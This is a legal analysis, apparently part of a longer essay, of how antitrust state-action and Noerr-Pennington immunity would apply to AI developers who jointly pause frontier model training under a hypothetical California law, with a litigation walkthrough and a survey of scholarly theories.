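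The administration has also tried to use the FTC's power over deceptive business practices. The order required the FTC to explain when state laws that require changes to truthful AI outputs conflict with the federal ban on deception. The agency proposed a policy statement about "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems, and Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) commented on it in July. TechFreedom (2026), a technology policy group, argues that the text of the FTC Act does not preempt any state law and that agency guidance cannot impose obligations on states. Even if the FTC were right about outputs, its theory would have little bearing on a state law that lets developers delay a model.

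The FTC can challenge a state-approved pause more directly by suing the developers and arguing that the state failed one of the *Midcal* tests. Its cases led to the rulings in *Ticor*, *Phoebe Putney* and the dental case, all of which narrowed the immunity. Ferguson is suspicious of exemptions, so the agency will probably examine any state approval closely.

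## How would the defence work if AI developers were sued?

Developers could still be sued, and they would have to raise state-action immunity as a defence and prove that it applied. If a judge rejected the defence early in the case, the developers would probably have to wait until the case ended to appeal. The defence would protect only what the state had authorised and supervised, so a court could excuse an approved pause and still award damages for any weeks when the developers had paused without approval.

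Suppose California passes the delay clause described earlier, effective 1 January 2028, and sets up an AI Office to run it. On 1 March four developers file an agreement to stop training their most capable models for a year, and they stop on 1 April. After a hearing, the Office approves the pause on 1 May but shortens it to six months. The developers do not resume training until the end of November. Subscribers then sue all four in federal court in San Francisco, seeking treble damages and an injunction, as the plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* have done. No court has heard a case like this, so its likely course has to be inferred from rulings about other industries.

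### Who has to prove what

The subscribers must prove that the developers agreed to restrain competition and that the restraint cost subscribers money. They could easily prove the agreement, because the developers had filed it with the state. Stan reports that the *Buist* plaintiffs plead that no exemption exists and that no agency compelled the companies' conduct. Subscribers suing over an approved pause would have to explain why the state's approval did not make the developers immune.

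The company claiming immunity, rather than the plaintiff, must show that its conduct meets both tests, according to FindLaw's *Can State Action Provide an Antitrust Defense* (2008), a reprint of a 1998 article. If the Office left no record of why it accepted a test threshold, the developers would need other evidence of its reasons, such as testimony from the Office's staff.

### Can a judge end the case early?

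The developers would first file a motion to dismiss, which requires the judge to assume that the facts in the complaint are true and decide whether they would amount to a violation. The developers could win on clear articulation, since the judge only has to read the statute. But active supervision depends on what officials did. If the subscribers plausibly alleged that the Office had approved the pause without examining the test results, the judge would normally have to accept that allegation at this stage.

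In *SolarCity v. Salt River Project*, the trial judge refused an early request to dismiss antitrust claims against a public power district, citing uncertainty about the district's business and even about its powers under state law. The district is the only supplier of traditional electricity in its area near Phoenix. It changed its rates in a way that heavily penalised customers who got power from their own systems. SolarCity, which sold and leased solar panels, alleged that applications for new systems fell by 96 per cent.

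The developers could still raise the defence if they lost this motion. As Judge Jordan noted in *SmileDirectClub, LLC v. Battle* (2021), the facts in a complaint might not be the facts at trial. After the two sides had exchanged documents and questioned witnesses, the developers could ask for summary judgment, which a judge grants when the evidence leaves no real factual dispute for a jury. A hearing transcript, a written decision and proof that the Office had shortened the pause would help the developers most at this stage.

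### Could the developers appeal at once?

Federal appeals courts normally hear appeals only after a case is over. They make an exception for a few rulings that conclusively settle a question separate from the merits and could not be effectively corrected after a final judgment. A ruling that denies a true immunity from suit can qualify, because a trial would destroy the right the defendant claims.

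In *SolarCity v. Salt River Project* (2017), the Ninth Circuit decided that state-action immunity does not give defendants a right to avoid a trial. Judge Friedland explained that *Parker* interpreted the Sherman Act rather than creating such a right. The defence shows that the Act does not forbid the defendant's conduct, and an appeals court can correct a mistake on that question after judgment. The power district argued that litigation would distract public officials, but the court held that distraction alone does not justify an early appeal.

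The Fifth Circuit had taken the opposite view in 1996, reasoning that early appeals protect a state's dignity and spare its officials the disruption of a trial. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed on 1 December 2017 to decide the question for public bodies, according to Willamette Law Online's *Salt River Project Agricultural Improvement and Power District v. SolarCity Corporation* (2017), but the parties settled before it ruled. In 2021 the Eleventh Circuit abandoned its own 1986 precedent and joined the Ninth. The U.S. Department of Justice's *En Banc Brief for the United States and the Federal Trade Commission* (2021) had supported the plaintiff.

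| Appeals court | Can a public body appeal at once? | Can a private company? |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth, Sixth and Ninth | No | No, by the same reasoning |
| Eleventh | No, since 2021 | No, since 2021 |
| Fifth | Yes, with exceptions | No |
| Third, Seventh and Tenth | Not decided | No |

The split therefore matters much more to a state agency than to AI developers. Before 2021 the Eleventh Circuit was the only circuit that let private companies appeal early, and Jordan observed that it had never explained why. The Fifth Circuit also does not let boards dominated by active market participants appeal early, according to A&O Shearman's *Fifth Circuit Reverses Decision Of Immediate Appealability Of State Action Immunity Defense*.

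A recent ruling outside antitrust law makes a change unlikely. In *GEO Group v. Menocal* (February 2026), a company that ran an immigration detention centre argued that its federal contract had authorised the work rules that detainees challenged. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the company could not appeal early, because its defence depended on whether it had acted lawfully. That defence fails if the government's authorisation was invalid or the contractor exceeded it. State-action immunity similarly depends on what the state authorised. However, Justice Alito, who agreed with the result, thought courts should look more broadly at the public interests at stake.

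The developers would have a few other routes to an early appeal. The trial judge could certify an important and disputed legal question for immediate appeal. Whether the delay clause displaces competition might qualify, since no court would have interpreted the clause before. Whether officials properly supervised the pause would not qualify, because that is mostly a question of fact. If the judge ordered the developers to abandon the agreement, they could appeal the injunction immediately. They could also ask the appeals court to review a decision to let the subscribers sue as a class.

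### What a long case would cost

*GEO Group* shows how long this can take. A former detainee sued in 2014, the trial judge rejected the company's defence in 2022, and the case had still not gone to trial when the Supreme Court ruled in 2026. The failed appeal took more than three of those years. The American Antitrust Institute argued in *SolarCity* that automatic appeals would burden plaintiffs and the courts. But without them, a company with a good defence may have to pay for years of evidence-gathering before an appeals court can correct the trial judge's mistake.

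The state would bear some of the burden of a lawsuit even if nobody sued it. *Auraria Student Housing at the Regency v. Campus Village Apartments*, a 2013 Tenth Circuit ruling reproduced on FindLaw, concerned a Denver apartment company whose agreement with a public university required most new full-time students to live in its building. A rival sued only the company but listed 16 university officials as witnesses, including the chancellor. The court refused an early appeal and suggested that a protective order could limit the disruption. An AI office with only a few experts could struggle to supervise a pause while those experts prepared to testify about it.

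Antitrust law also puts pressure on defendants to settle. Each developer is liable for all the damages the group caused, cannot make the others contribute, and must pay the subscribers' legal fees if it loses. Suppose 10 million subscribers lost $1 a month over the eight months from April to November. Their loss would be $80 million, which the court would triple to $240 million. If three developers settled for $90 million in total, the fourth could owe the remaining $150 million.

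Immunity for the six approved months would leave only April and November, with a loss of $20 million and damages of $60 million.

### Conduct outside the approved agreement

The Office's approval in May would not cover April, when the developers had stopped work but the state had not yet made any decision, or November, when the approval had expired. Each developer could lawfully choose on its own to stay idle, but the subscribers would argue that four rivals who all waited another month were still following their agreement. The subscribers would have four years to sue over each period.

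Talks need their own protection. If the clause expressly allowed developers to negotiate a proposal, ordinary bargaining in January and February 2028 should be safe. If it did not, developers could argue that they were preparing a joint request to the Office. Neither argument would protect a developer that told its rivals its planned subscription prices during those talks. The clause would not protect talks held before it took effect.

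Suppose the developers also agreed in June not to cut subscription prices during the pause. The delay clause would not cover this promise, and the promise could also put the pause's immunity at risk. The subscribers could argue that the Office had approved only part of the agreement and therefore could not have judged how the whole agreement would affect customers.

### Lobbying together, and where that protection stops

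Noerr-Pennington immunity would protect the developers' joint campaign for the delay clause. In the doctrine's first case, *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), railroads had run a publicity campaign for laws that would make it harder for truckers to compete. The campaign also hurt the truckers' relations with their customers. Elhauge's *Making Sense of Antitrust Petitioning Immunity* (1992) recounts that the Supreme Court protected the railroads from liability for both effects, even though they had acted for profit and regardless of whether their methods were deceptive.

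The rule would also cover a statement that senior employees of several AI laboratories signed in July 2026, which called on government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. Huamani's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that the *Buist* plaintiffs cite the statement as a sign that the alleged coordination began before September. Signing it could not by itself violate antitrust law. But under *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965), a judge may let a jury hear about lobbying if it helps to explain the purpose of other conduct.

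The protection would end if the developers withheld models in 2027 to press the legislature to act. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers who represented poor defendants in Washington, D.C., had refused new cases until the city raised their fees. The Supreme Court denied them immunity because their boycott had restrained trade before the city acted. Elhauge explains such results by asking who imposed the restraint and whether they stood to profit from it. By that test, a pause imposed by a disinterested legislature differs from one that developers impose on their customers to get a law passed.

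Developers would also have to be careful about what they told the Office. The Supreme Court held in *Walker Process Equipment v. Food Machinery & Chemical Corp.* (1965) that a company could face antitrust liability for enforcing a patent it had obtained by fraud. A developer that exaggerated a danger by falsifying a test score in its filing would therefore have weaker protection than one that exaggerated the same danger in a newspaper advertisement.

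Asking a private body for help may not count as petitioning, even when that body has government powers. In *Continental Ore Co. v. Union Carbide & Carbon Corp.* (1962), Canada had let one producer's subsidiary buy and allocate the metal vanadium. The Supreme Court refused to protect the producer's efforts to get the subsidiary to shut out a competitor. If the Office let a consortium of developers decide who could resume training, lobbying the consortium to keep a rival from resuming could also be unprotected.

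Noerr-Pennington would not end the case against the developers any sooner than state-action immunity would. In *Acoustic Systems Inc v. Wenger Corporation* (2000), Judge Dennis, writing for the Fifth Circuit, refused to let a private company appeal early on either defence.

### If the state's scheme proves defective

If a California court later ruled that the Office broke state law by approving the pause without enough public notice, the developers would probably keep their immunity for what they did before the ruling. In *Lease Lights v. Public Service Co. of Oklahoma* (1988), a utility had followed lighting rates that its state regulator approved in 1975 and the state's supreme court overturned eight years later. The Tenth Circuit protected the utility's earlier conduct, reasoning that regulated companies would otherwise have to ask a court to check every order before obeying it.

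The Ninth Circuit had taken a similar view in *Llewellyn v. Crothers* (1985), holding that conduct does not lose immunity merely because the state's action was "imperfect in execution under its own law". In *Yeager's Fuel v. Pennsylvania Power & Light* (1994), the Third Circuit extended this protection to conduct under a policy that the state later changed. A Pennsylvania bureau had let an electric utility pay builders to install electric heating, and the state later banned such payments. The utility kept its immunity for payments made before the ban.

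Good faith helps much less if officials never supervised the agreement. The utilities in *Lease Lights* and *Yeager's Fuel* had relied on decisions that officials actually made, but the insurers who lost in *Ticor* could not show that they had done so. If the Office signed the developers' agreement without reading the evidence, the developers could owe treble damages for all eight months, even if they had sincerely trusted the Office.

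The law is least settled on whether the defence survives if a federal court strikes down the delay clause for burdening interstate commerce. In 1994, a federal court in Georgia denied immunity to a county accused of excluding a rival landfill. It read the state's statute narrowly because a law authorising the exclusion would have violated the Commerce Clause. A year later, a federal court in Massachusetts held that private waste companies were immune for their contracts with a town, even though the town's ordinance violated the Commerce Clause.

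The article that FindLaw reprints proposes that companies that reasonably relied on an apparently valid state law should owe no treble damages for what they did before a court struck it down, provided the state had actively supervised them. Customers could still get an injunction at any time, and companies would owe treble damages for anything they continued after the ruling. This would be fair to developers who had followed the Office's orders, but it would leave subscribers without compensation for a pause that the state had no power to approve.

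No state can adopt this limit, because treble damages come from a federal statute. Congress could, and it already lets some joint research ventures cap their liability at actual damages. In the hypothetical case, this limit would cut the largest possible award from $240 million to $80 million.

### Does the doctrine bind the FTC?

In *Parker*, the Supreme Court interpreted the Sherman Act, but the FTC enforces its own statute, which bans "unfair methods of competition" and can cover conduct that the Sherman Act does not. The agency could argue that state-action immunity is no defence under that statute.

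The cases give this argument little support. The FTC brought *Ticor*, *Phoebe Putney* and the dental case, and in each the Supreme Court applied the ordinary tests for immunity. Friedland cites the three as examples of how a defendant can use the doctrine even against the federal government. In *California State Board of Optometry v. FTC* (1990), the D.C. Circuit struck down an FTC rule that would have overridden state limits on optometrists' businesses, holding that a state acting as a sovereign is not a "person" under the FTC Act. The Supreme Court does not appear to have ruled on that point, but a developer whose pause met both tests should have a defence against the FTC too.

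Unlike the subscribers, the FTC cannot win treble damages, but it can try the case before its own judge and order companies to end an agreement. In 2019 the Fifth Circuit refused to hear an early appeal from Louisiana's appraisers' board, which had lost its immunity defence before the FTC. The court reasoned that the FTC Act lets courts review only the agency's cease-and-desist orders, according to Niesel (2025). Developers could therefore have to complete the agency's whole process before any court considered their immunity.

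### The hypothetical pause from lobbying to judgment

The timeline assumes that the delay clause does not mention negotiations, and that the Office examined the evidence before it approved the pause.

| Date | What happens | Position | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2027 | The developers lobby together for the clause. | Protected | Noerr-Pennington covers requests for legislation. |
| Summer 2027 | They withhold models until the legislature acts. | Exposed | A boycott is not a request to government. |
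| January–February 2028 | They negotiate a proposal. | Uncertain | The clause does not expressly permit talks. |
| 1 March | They file the agreement. | Protected | An honest filing is a request to government. |
| April | They stop training before the Office decides. | Exposed | The state has approved nothing. |
| May–October | They follow the approved terms. | Protected | The state authorised the pause and reviewed its terms. |
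| June | They agree not to cut prices. | Exposed | The Office never saw this promise. |
| August | They add another model to the pause, and the Office agrees without checking its test results. | Uncertain | *Ticor* may excuse an infrequent lapse, but the developers must prove supervision. |
| November | They continue the pause together. | Exposed | The approval has expired. |
| 2029 | A state court finds that the Office gave too little public notice. | Probably protected for May–October | The developers reasonably relied on an official decision. |
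| 2030 | A federal court strikes down the clause under the Commerce Clause. | Uncertain for May–October; exposed for any later pause | Courts disagree about reliance on an unconstitutional law. |

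## Is state-action immunity good policy for AI safety?

State-action immunity is easier to defend when disinterested officials approve a short pause after a model fails a test than when the leading developers design a general slowdown. Scholars have argued for half a century over whether states should be able to suspend competition. The main theories predate frontier AI, so applying them to a pause requires inference.

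Suppose California has enacted the delay clause described earlier. A safety test shows that a model could help someone build biological weapons, and four developers ask to stop training similar models for six months. The state's AI Office examines the evidence, shortens the pause to four months and approves it. The pause would probably be immune under current law, but the theories differ on whether it ought to be.

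### Who pays for the rule, and who lobbied for it

Many critics of the doctrine start from public choice theory, which assumes that people in government pursue their own interests much as companies do. A few companies that each stand to gain millions will lobby harder than millions of customers who each lose a few dollars. *Does Interest Group Theory Justify More Intrusive Judicial Review* (Elhauge 1991) lists twelve legal scholars who used such ideas to argue that judges should defer less to political outcomes.

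One of the twelve, Frank Easterbrook, later a federal appeals judge, argued in *Antitrust and the Economics of Federalism* (1983) that federal antitrust law should override an inefficient state rule only if the rule raised prices for people in other states, who, unlike residents, cannot vote against the legislators responsible. Most customers of the four developers live outside California, so under this theory the pause would lose its immunity unless a judge found it efficient.

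Easterbrook also doubted the value of active supervision. He argued that it does not stop interest groups from winning favours and may push states towards the most wasteful kind of regulation. A state that would have accepted a brief voluntary delay might have to set up a permanent office to supervise it.

John Wiley, a law professor, proposed a different test in 1986. A state rule would lose its immunity if it restrained competition, did not directly address a substantial market failure, and resulted from decisive lobbying by producers who stood to profit. Plaintiffs could prove the lobbying directly or ask the court to infer it from the rule itself.

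If the four developers had campaigned for the delay clause, plaintiffs could probably prove the lobbying. The pause could still survive, because danger to bystanders is a standard example of market failure. People who never buy a model may suffer if someone uses it to make a weapon, and the model's price does not reflect that risk. A general slowdown that was not triggered by a failed test would be harder to justify.

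Wiley's test could also protect more than current law does. If voters approved private price-fixing by referendum because they wanted to help workers in a declining industry, the test would immunise it without any supervision. A ballot measure sponsored by AI safety groups could therefore let developers agree to pause development with no official review. This is a serious weakness, because the voters' good motives would not stop the developers from misusing their immunity.

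### Garland's defence of state politics

Merrick Garland, then a lawyer in private practice and later US attorney general, rejected the efficiency and lobbying tests in *Antitrust and State Action* (1987). He compared the efficiency test to *Lochner v. New York* (1905), in which the Supreme Court struck down a limit on bakers' working hours. Judges in that era asked whether a state's economic rules had a proper purpose, used suitable means and were reasonable overall. The Court gave up that role in the 1930s. Garland warned that an efficiency test would restore it and put zoning, rent control and minimum wages at risk.

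In the California case, a federal judge would have to decide how likely the model was to help someone build a weapon, whether delaying its release would have been enough, and whether the added safety was worth slower progress. State officials could get these questions wrong too, but voters can replace the people who appointed them.

Garland objects to the lobbying test on First Amendment grounds. If campaigning for a law could cause a court to strike it down, companies would have little reason to campaign. Courts would also find it hard to decide who counts as a producer. When insurers and consumer advocates both want airbags in cars, a court cannot easily say which of them produced the rule. It would have the same difficulty with an AI pause, which developers, safety charities and workers worried about their jobs might all support.

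Wiley replied that Congress could correct a mistaken reading of the Sherman Act by statute, but not a decision like *Lochner*, which interpreted the Constitution. Wiley added that courts already examine the motives behind laws that may discriminate against racial minorities or people from other states. Garland answered in *Antitrust and Federalism* that courts do so to protect constitutional values, while economic competition is only a statutory value.

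Under Garland's theory, a state may regulate its economy badly, but it may not simply give competitors the power to restrain trade. California's pause would be immune because the AI Office controlled its terms, regardless of whether the pause was wise or who had lobbied for the clause.

The historical case for this deference is open to dispute. Meese (2015) criticises the Supreme Court for assuming that Congress chose to hold back out of respect for the states, and agrees with the antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp that this intention is fictional. Garland relies on the silence of Congress, arguing that if it had meant to overturn hundreds of state laws, someone would probably have mentioned it. That is a fair reason to require a clear statement from Congress, but it does little to show whether the resulting rule is good policy.

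### Elhauge's test of who decided

*The Scope of Antitrust Process* (Elhauge 1991) argues that a restraint should be immune if financially disinterested and politically accountable people control its terms and approve them before it takes effect. Officials count as accountable if their authority goes back to an election, even through a chain of appointments. In Elhauge's view, antitrust law assumes only that people who profit from a restraint cannot be trusted to decide whether the public needs it, not that competition is always best.

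California's pause would pass if the governor had appointed the head of the Office and that person had no stake in an AI company. It would fail if the developers paused before the Office ruled. Approval by an independent safety charity would not be enough, because the charity, though disinterested, would not be accountable to voters.

Elhauge accepts that industries sometimes capture disinterested officials, but doubts that judges could fix this by reviewing laws for capture. More litigation makes legal change more expensive for everyone, and organised industries can afford it better than scattered customers.

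Requiring an official decision can make capture less profitable, as Elhauge shows with an imaginary industry of four producers. The producers would most want a statute that let them fix prices themselves, because they could adjust prices whenever the market changed. If a state agency sets the prices, they must persuade it again each time they want a change. The four AI developers would have the same problem if the Office approved pauses for only a few months at a time.

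Inman and Rubinfeld (1997), in *Making sense of the antitrust state-action doctrine*, weigh political participation against economic efficiency. On that approach, harm to people outside California would count against the state's pause but wouldn't settle the matter, because Californians would have less say if federal courts decided.

| Theory | What a court would examine | Likely result for California's pause |
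|---|---|---|
| Easterbrook | Does an inefficient rule overcharge people in other states? | Not immune, unless the judge finds it efficient |
| Wiley | Does the rule address a market failure, and did producers obtain it? | Immune if the evidence shows a real danger |
| Garland | Did the state keep control of the restraint? | Immune |
| Elhauge | Did disinterested, accountable officials approve the terms first? | Immune |
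| Inman and Rubinfeld | How do costs to outsiders compare with the value of local participation? | Uncertain |

Elhauge's test suits AI best. It addresses the main suspicion about the developers, that they would profit from their own pause, without requiring a judge to decide how dangerous a model is. It does less to address the effects on people in other states.

### Critics of broad immunity

Garland saw growing deference to the states in the Supreme Court's decisions of the 1980s. The Court had also upheld laws that industries plainly wanted, including, in 1978, a California rule that let established car dealers delay new competitors nearby. According to an abstract Zywicki posted online for a later paper, public choice thinking has since slowly moved courts towards less deference to state regulators.

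The FTC encouraged this change. In June 2001 it set up a State Action Task Force, which reported in 2003. The agency's chairman, Muris, complained in *Clarifying the State Action and Noerr Exemptions* that some courts had based immunity on vague grants of power and extended it to bodies made up of market participants. The task force considered how to make the clear-articulation test reflect what a state actually intended, and how to give the supervision test "teeth". The Supreme Court later tightened both tests in *Phoebe Putney* and the dental-board case.

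Muris also objected that states could make outsiders pay for their restraints, and gave California's raisin programme as an example. The Court has not acted on that concern. Hovenkamp (2015) points out in *Rediscovering Capture* that neither *Midcal* test depends on a restraint's effect on other states. Federal courts can therefore intervene when a state supervises a restraint poorly, even if it harms only that state's residents, but a well-supervised restraint can still be immune when outsiders bear most of its costs.

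Before the dental ruling, Aaron Edlin and Rebecca Haw made a similar criticism of licensing boards, arguing that those dominated by the professions they license should face antitrust suits. In *The New Antitrust Federalism* (2016), Haw, by then writing as Allensworth, observed that federal courts now judge how a state agency makes its decisions, where they once tried to separate state action from private cartels. States can therefore earn immunity by improving their procedures. But an AI office could hold hearings and give careful reasons for its decisions while still depending on the developers to explain what the tests mean.

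FTC staff suggested a more demanding procedure when several states considered letting doctors bargain jointly with insurers. A supervisor would issue a written decision that addressed the harm to competition and tried to quantify the effect on consumers and prices. An AI office could similarly estimate what customers would lose during a pause. The estimate would be rough, but critics could see which losses officials had considered and challenge the figures.

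*State Power and Anticompetitive Conduct* (Day, 2023) disputes the assumption that elections hold states accountable. Some states grant companies exclusive rights to sell to prisoners, who then pay monopoly prices for food and medicine. Some also offer the licensing exam for manicurists only in English, which has kept Vietnamese immigrants out of the trade. Prisoners and immigrants often cannot vote, so the states have little to fear from them. Day argues that this undermines the Supreme Court's reasons for the immunity, and notes that English judges developed the common law of competition in response to government-granted monopolies.

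AI customers in other states are not vulnerable in the same way, and many are large businesses. But they also can't vote in California. Day's criticism would apply more directly if a pause mainly delayed cheap models used by people who could not afford the alternatives.

### When the benefits also cross state borders

Easterbrook's concern about exported costs is less decisive for AI because a successful pause would export safety as well. Suppose a pause gives the whole country a benefit *B* at a cost *C*. California receives a share *b* of the benefit and bears a share *c* of the cost. If state officials care only about Californians, they will approve the pause when

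*bB* > *cC*

The country as a whole gains when *B* > *C*. California's officials will make the right choice for the country if the state's share of the benefits equals its share of the costs, however much of the cost falls on outsiders, but they can go wrong if the shares differ.

Heavy use of AI could make California too reluctant to approve a pause. If Californians received 11.5 per cent of the benefit, in line with their share of the population, but bore 25 per cent of the cost, their officials would reject any pause whose total benefits were less than about 2.2 times its total costs. That would include some pauses whose benefits to the country exceeded their costs.

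The developers' profits could have the opposite effect. Suppose a pause costs customers $100 million, of which Californians pay $11.5 million. If less competition raises the developers' profits, and $20 million of the gain reaches Californian workers, shareholders and the state treasury, California gains $8.5 million on net even if the pause prevents no harm.

Elhauge recognised this danger. A state's residents can share a financial interest in a restraint when local companies have market power over outsiders, and even an official with no personal stake represents those residents. But Elhauge distinguished this from ordinary safety rules, which may cost outsiders a great deal without exploiting them. A pause that came with higher subscription prices would look more like exploitation.

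Elhauge argued in 1991 that states could keep their antitrust immunity because courts already used the dormant Commerce Clause to stop states from exploiting people in other states. That safeguard has been less certain since the Supreme Court upheld California's pork law in *Ross*. A state-supervised pause in AI development that treated every developer alike might escape both antitrust and dormant Commerce Clause review.

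Elhauge also argued that Americans must tolerate some spillovers for local government to be meaningful, because a national government may be too remote to understand local problems. This argument is weak for frontier AI, since a dangerous model threatens Chicago as much as Sacramento. A better argument for state action is that Congress, which represents everyone affected, has not passed a pacing law.

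Muris acknowledged that immunity also lets regulators learn from the "natural experiments" that different state systems create. Researchers learned about supervised hospital mergers by comparing prices under different state rules. States could not compare the effects of a training pause as easily, because a pause would delay the same models everywhere. They could still compare procedures, such as how quickly two offices reviewed a failed test and how often independent experts agreed with each office.

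### Rivals with no say

Smaller rivals have more to fear from the rules that might accompany a pause among the leading developers than from the pause itself. A state might forbid cloud companies from serving developers that refused to join the pause, or set a safety standard that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, could not meet.

Legislators can aim such rules at a particular company. McGowan and Lemley describe an Arizona senator who wanted to stop Bank of America from acquiring a rival by capping any one bank's share of the state's deposits at 30 per cent. After learning that the bank would hold only 29 per cent, the senator said the state would lower the cap to 25. McGowan and Lemley remark that states have enormous power to rearrange competition in almost any field. Legislators might be able to change a computing threshold in an AI law just as easily.

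Elhauge partly answers this by pointing out that when a state shuts out sellers from elsewhere, its own consumers also lose, and they can oppose the rule on the sellers' behalf. Californian businesses that rely on open-weight models would have a reason to object if a pause agreement threatened those models. But they might not organise in time, and few people would lobby for a model that did not yet exist.

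The theories also differ on how much harm to rivals should matter. Garland would leave that question to state politics. Wiley would treat a rule that protected the leading developers from competition as strong evidence of capture, but would still uphold it if it addressed a real market failure. Upholding it could be right if open-weight models posed the danger the rule was meant to prevent, since a developer cannot recall a model that people have downloaded. An office should therefore have to explain why a restriction on outsiders was necessary, separately from its reasons for approving the pause.

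### The 2026 argument over exemptions

Most of the argument in 2026 has been about a federal exemption. Hanley and Rao call the companies' request a ruse, but they propose a way to structure safety talks among developers until "real leadership arrives in Washington".

For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published on 17 November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a panel of antitrust experts whether existing law could handle an agreement to slow or coordinate the release of new AI capabilities, or whether companies needed an exemption or guidance. Most respondents, who answered anonymously, opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance from the federal agencies.

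Their reasons varied. One wanted the government to regulate AI in advance, because the major developers had shown that their incentives did not lead them to protect the public. Another thought a standard-setting organisation might handle safety under existing law. A third warned that industries had often set anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". At least one would accept an exemption for explicit coordination, fearing a "slippery slope" without clear rules.

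The respondent who answered in the most detail raised the problem from *Professional Engineers*. If agencies or courts excused a loss of competition because it made AI safer, they would be weighing matters outside their expertise, and other industries would ask for the same treatment. The respondent preferred guidance to a statute because agencies can change guidance more easily as technology develops.

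State supervision would answer part of that objection, though the Chamber did not mention it in its question. State officials would weigh safety against competition, and a federal antitrust court would ask only whether the state had authorised the agreement and supervised it properly. An AI office could also revise its test thresholds without a new statute. Guidance would be simpler, but it would not stop customers from suing over a pause.

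Amodei, Felstead and the sponsors of the Schiff–Banks bill all favour some form of narrow federal protection. The bill would require only notice before a delay, whereas under state-action immunity a state would have to approve the agreement. State approval gives the public more protection against a pause that mainly serves the developers.

However, the developers could choose which state to ask. A small state hoping to attract data centres might approve a weak agreement, and its approval could defeat Sherman Act claims throughout the country. The supervision test limits this risk, because a court can deny immunity if officials never examined the evidence. But if officials examined the evidence and cared more about local jobs than about customers in other states, the court would have no reason under either *Midcal* test to deny immunity.
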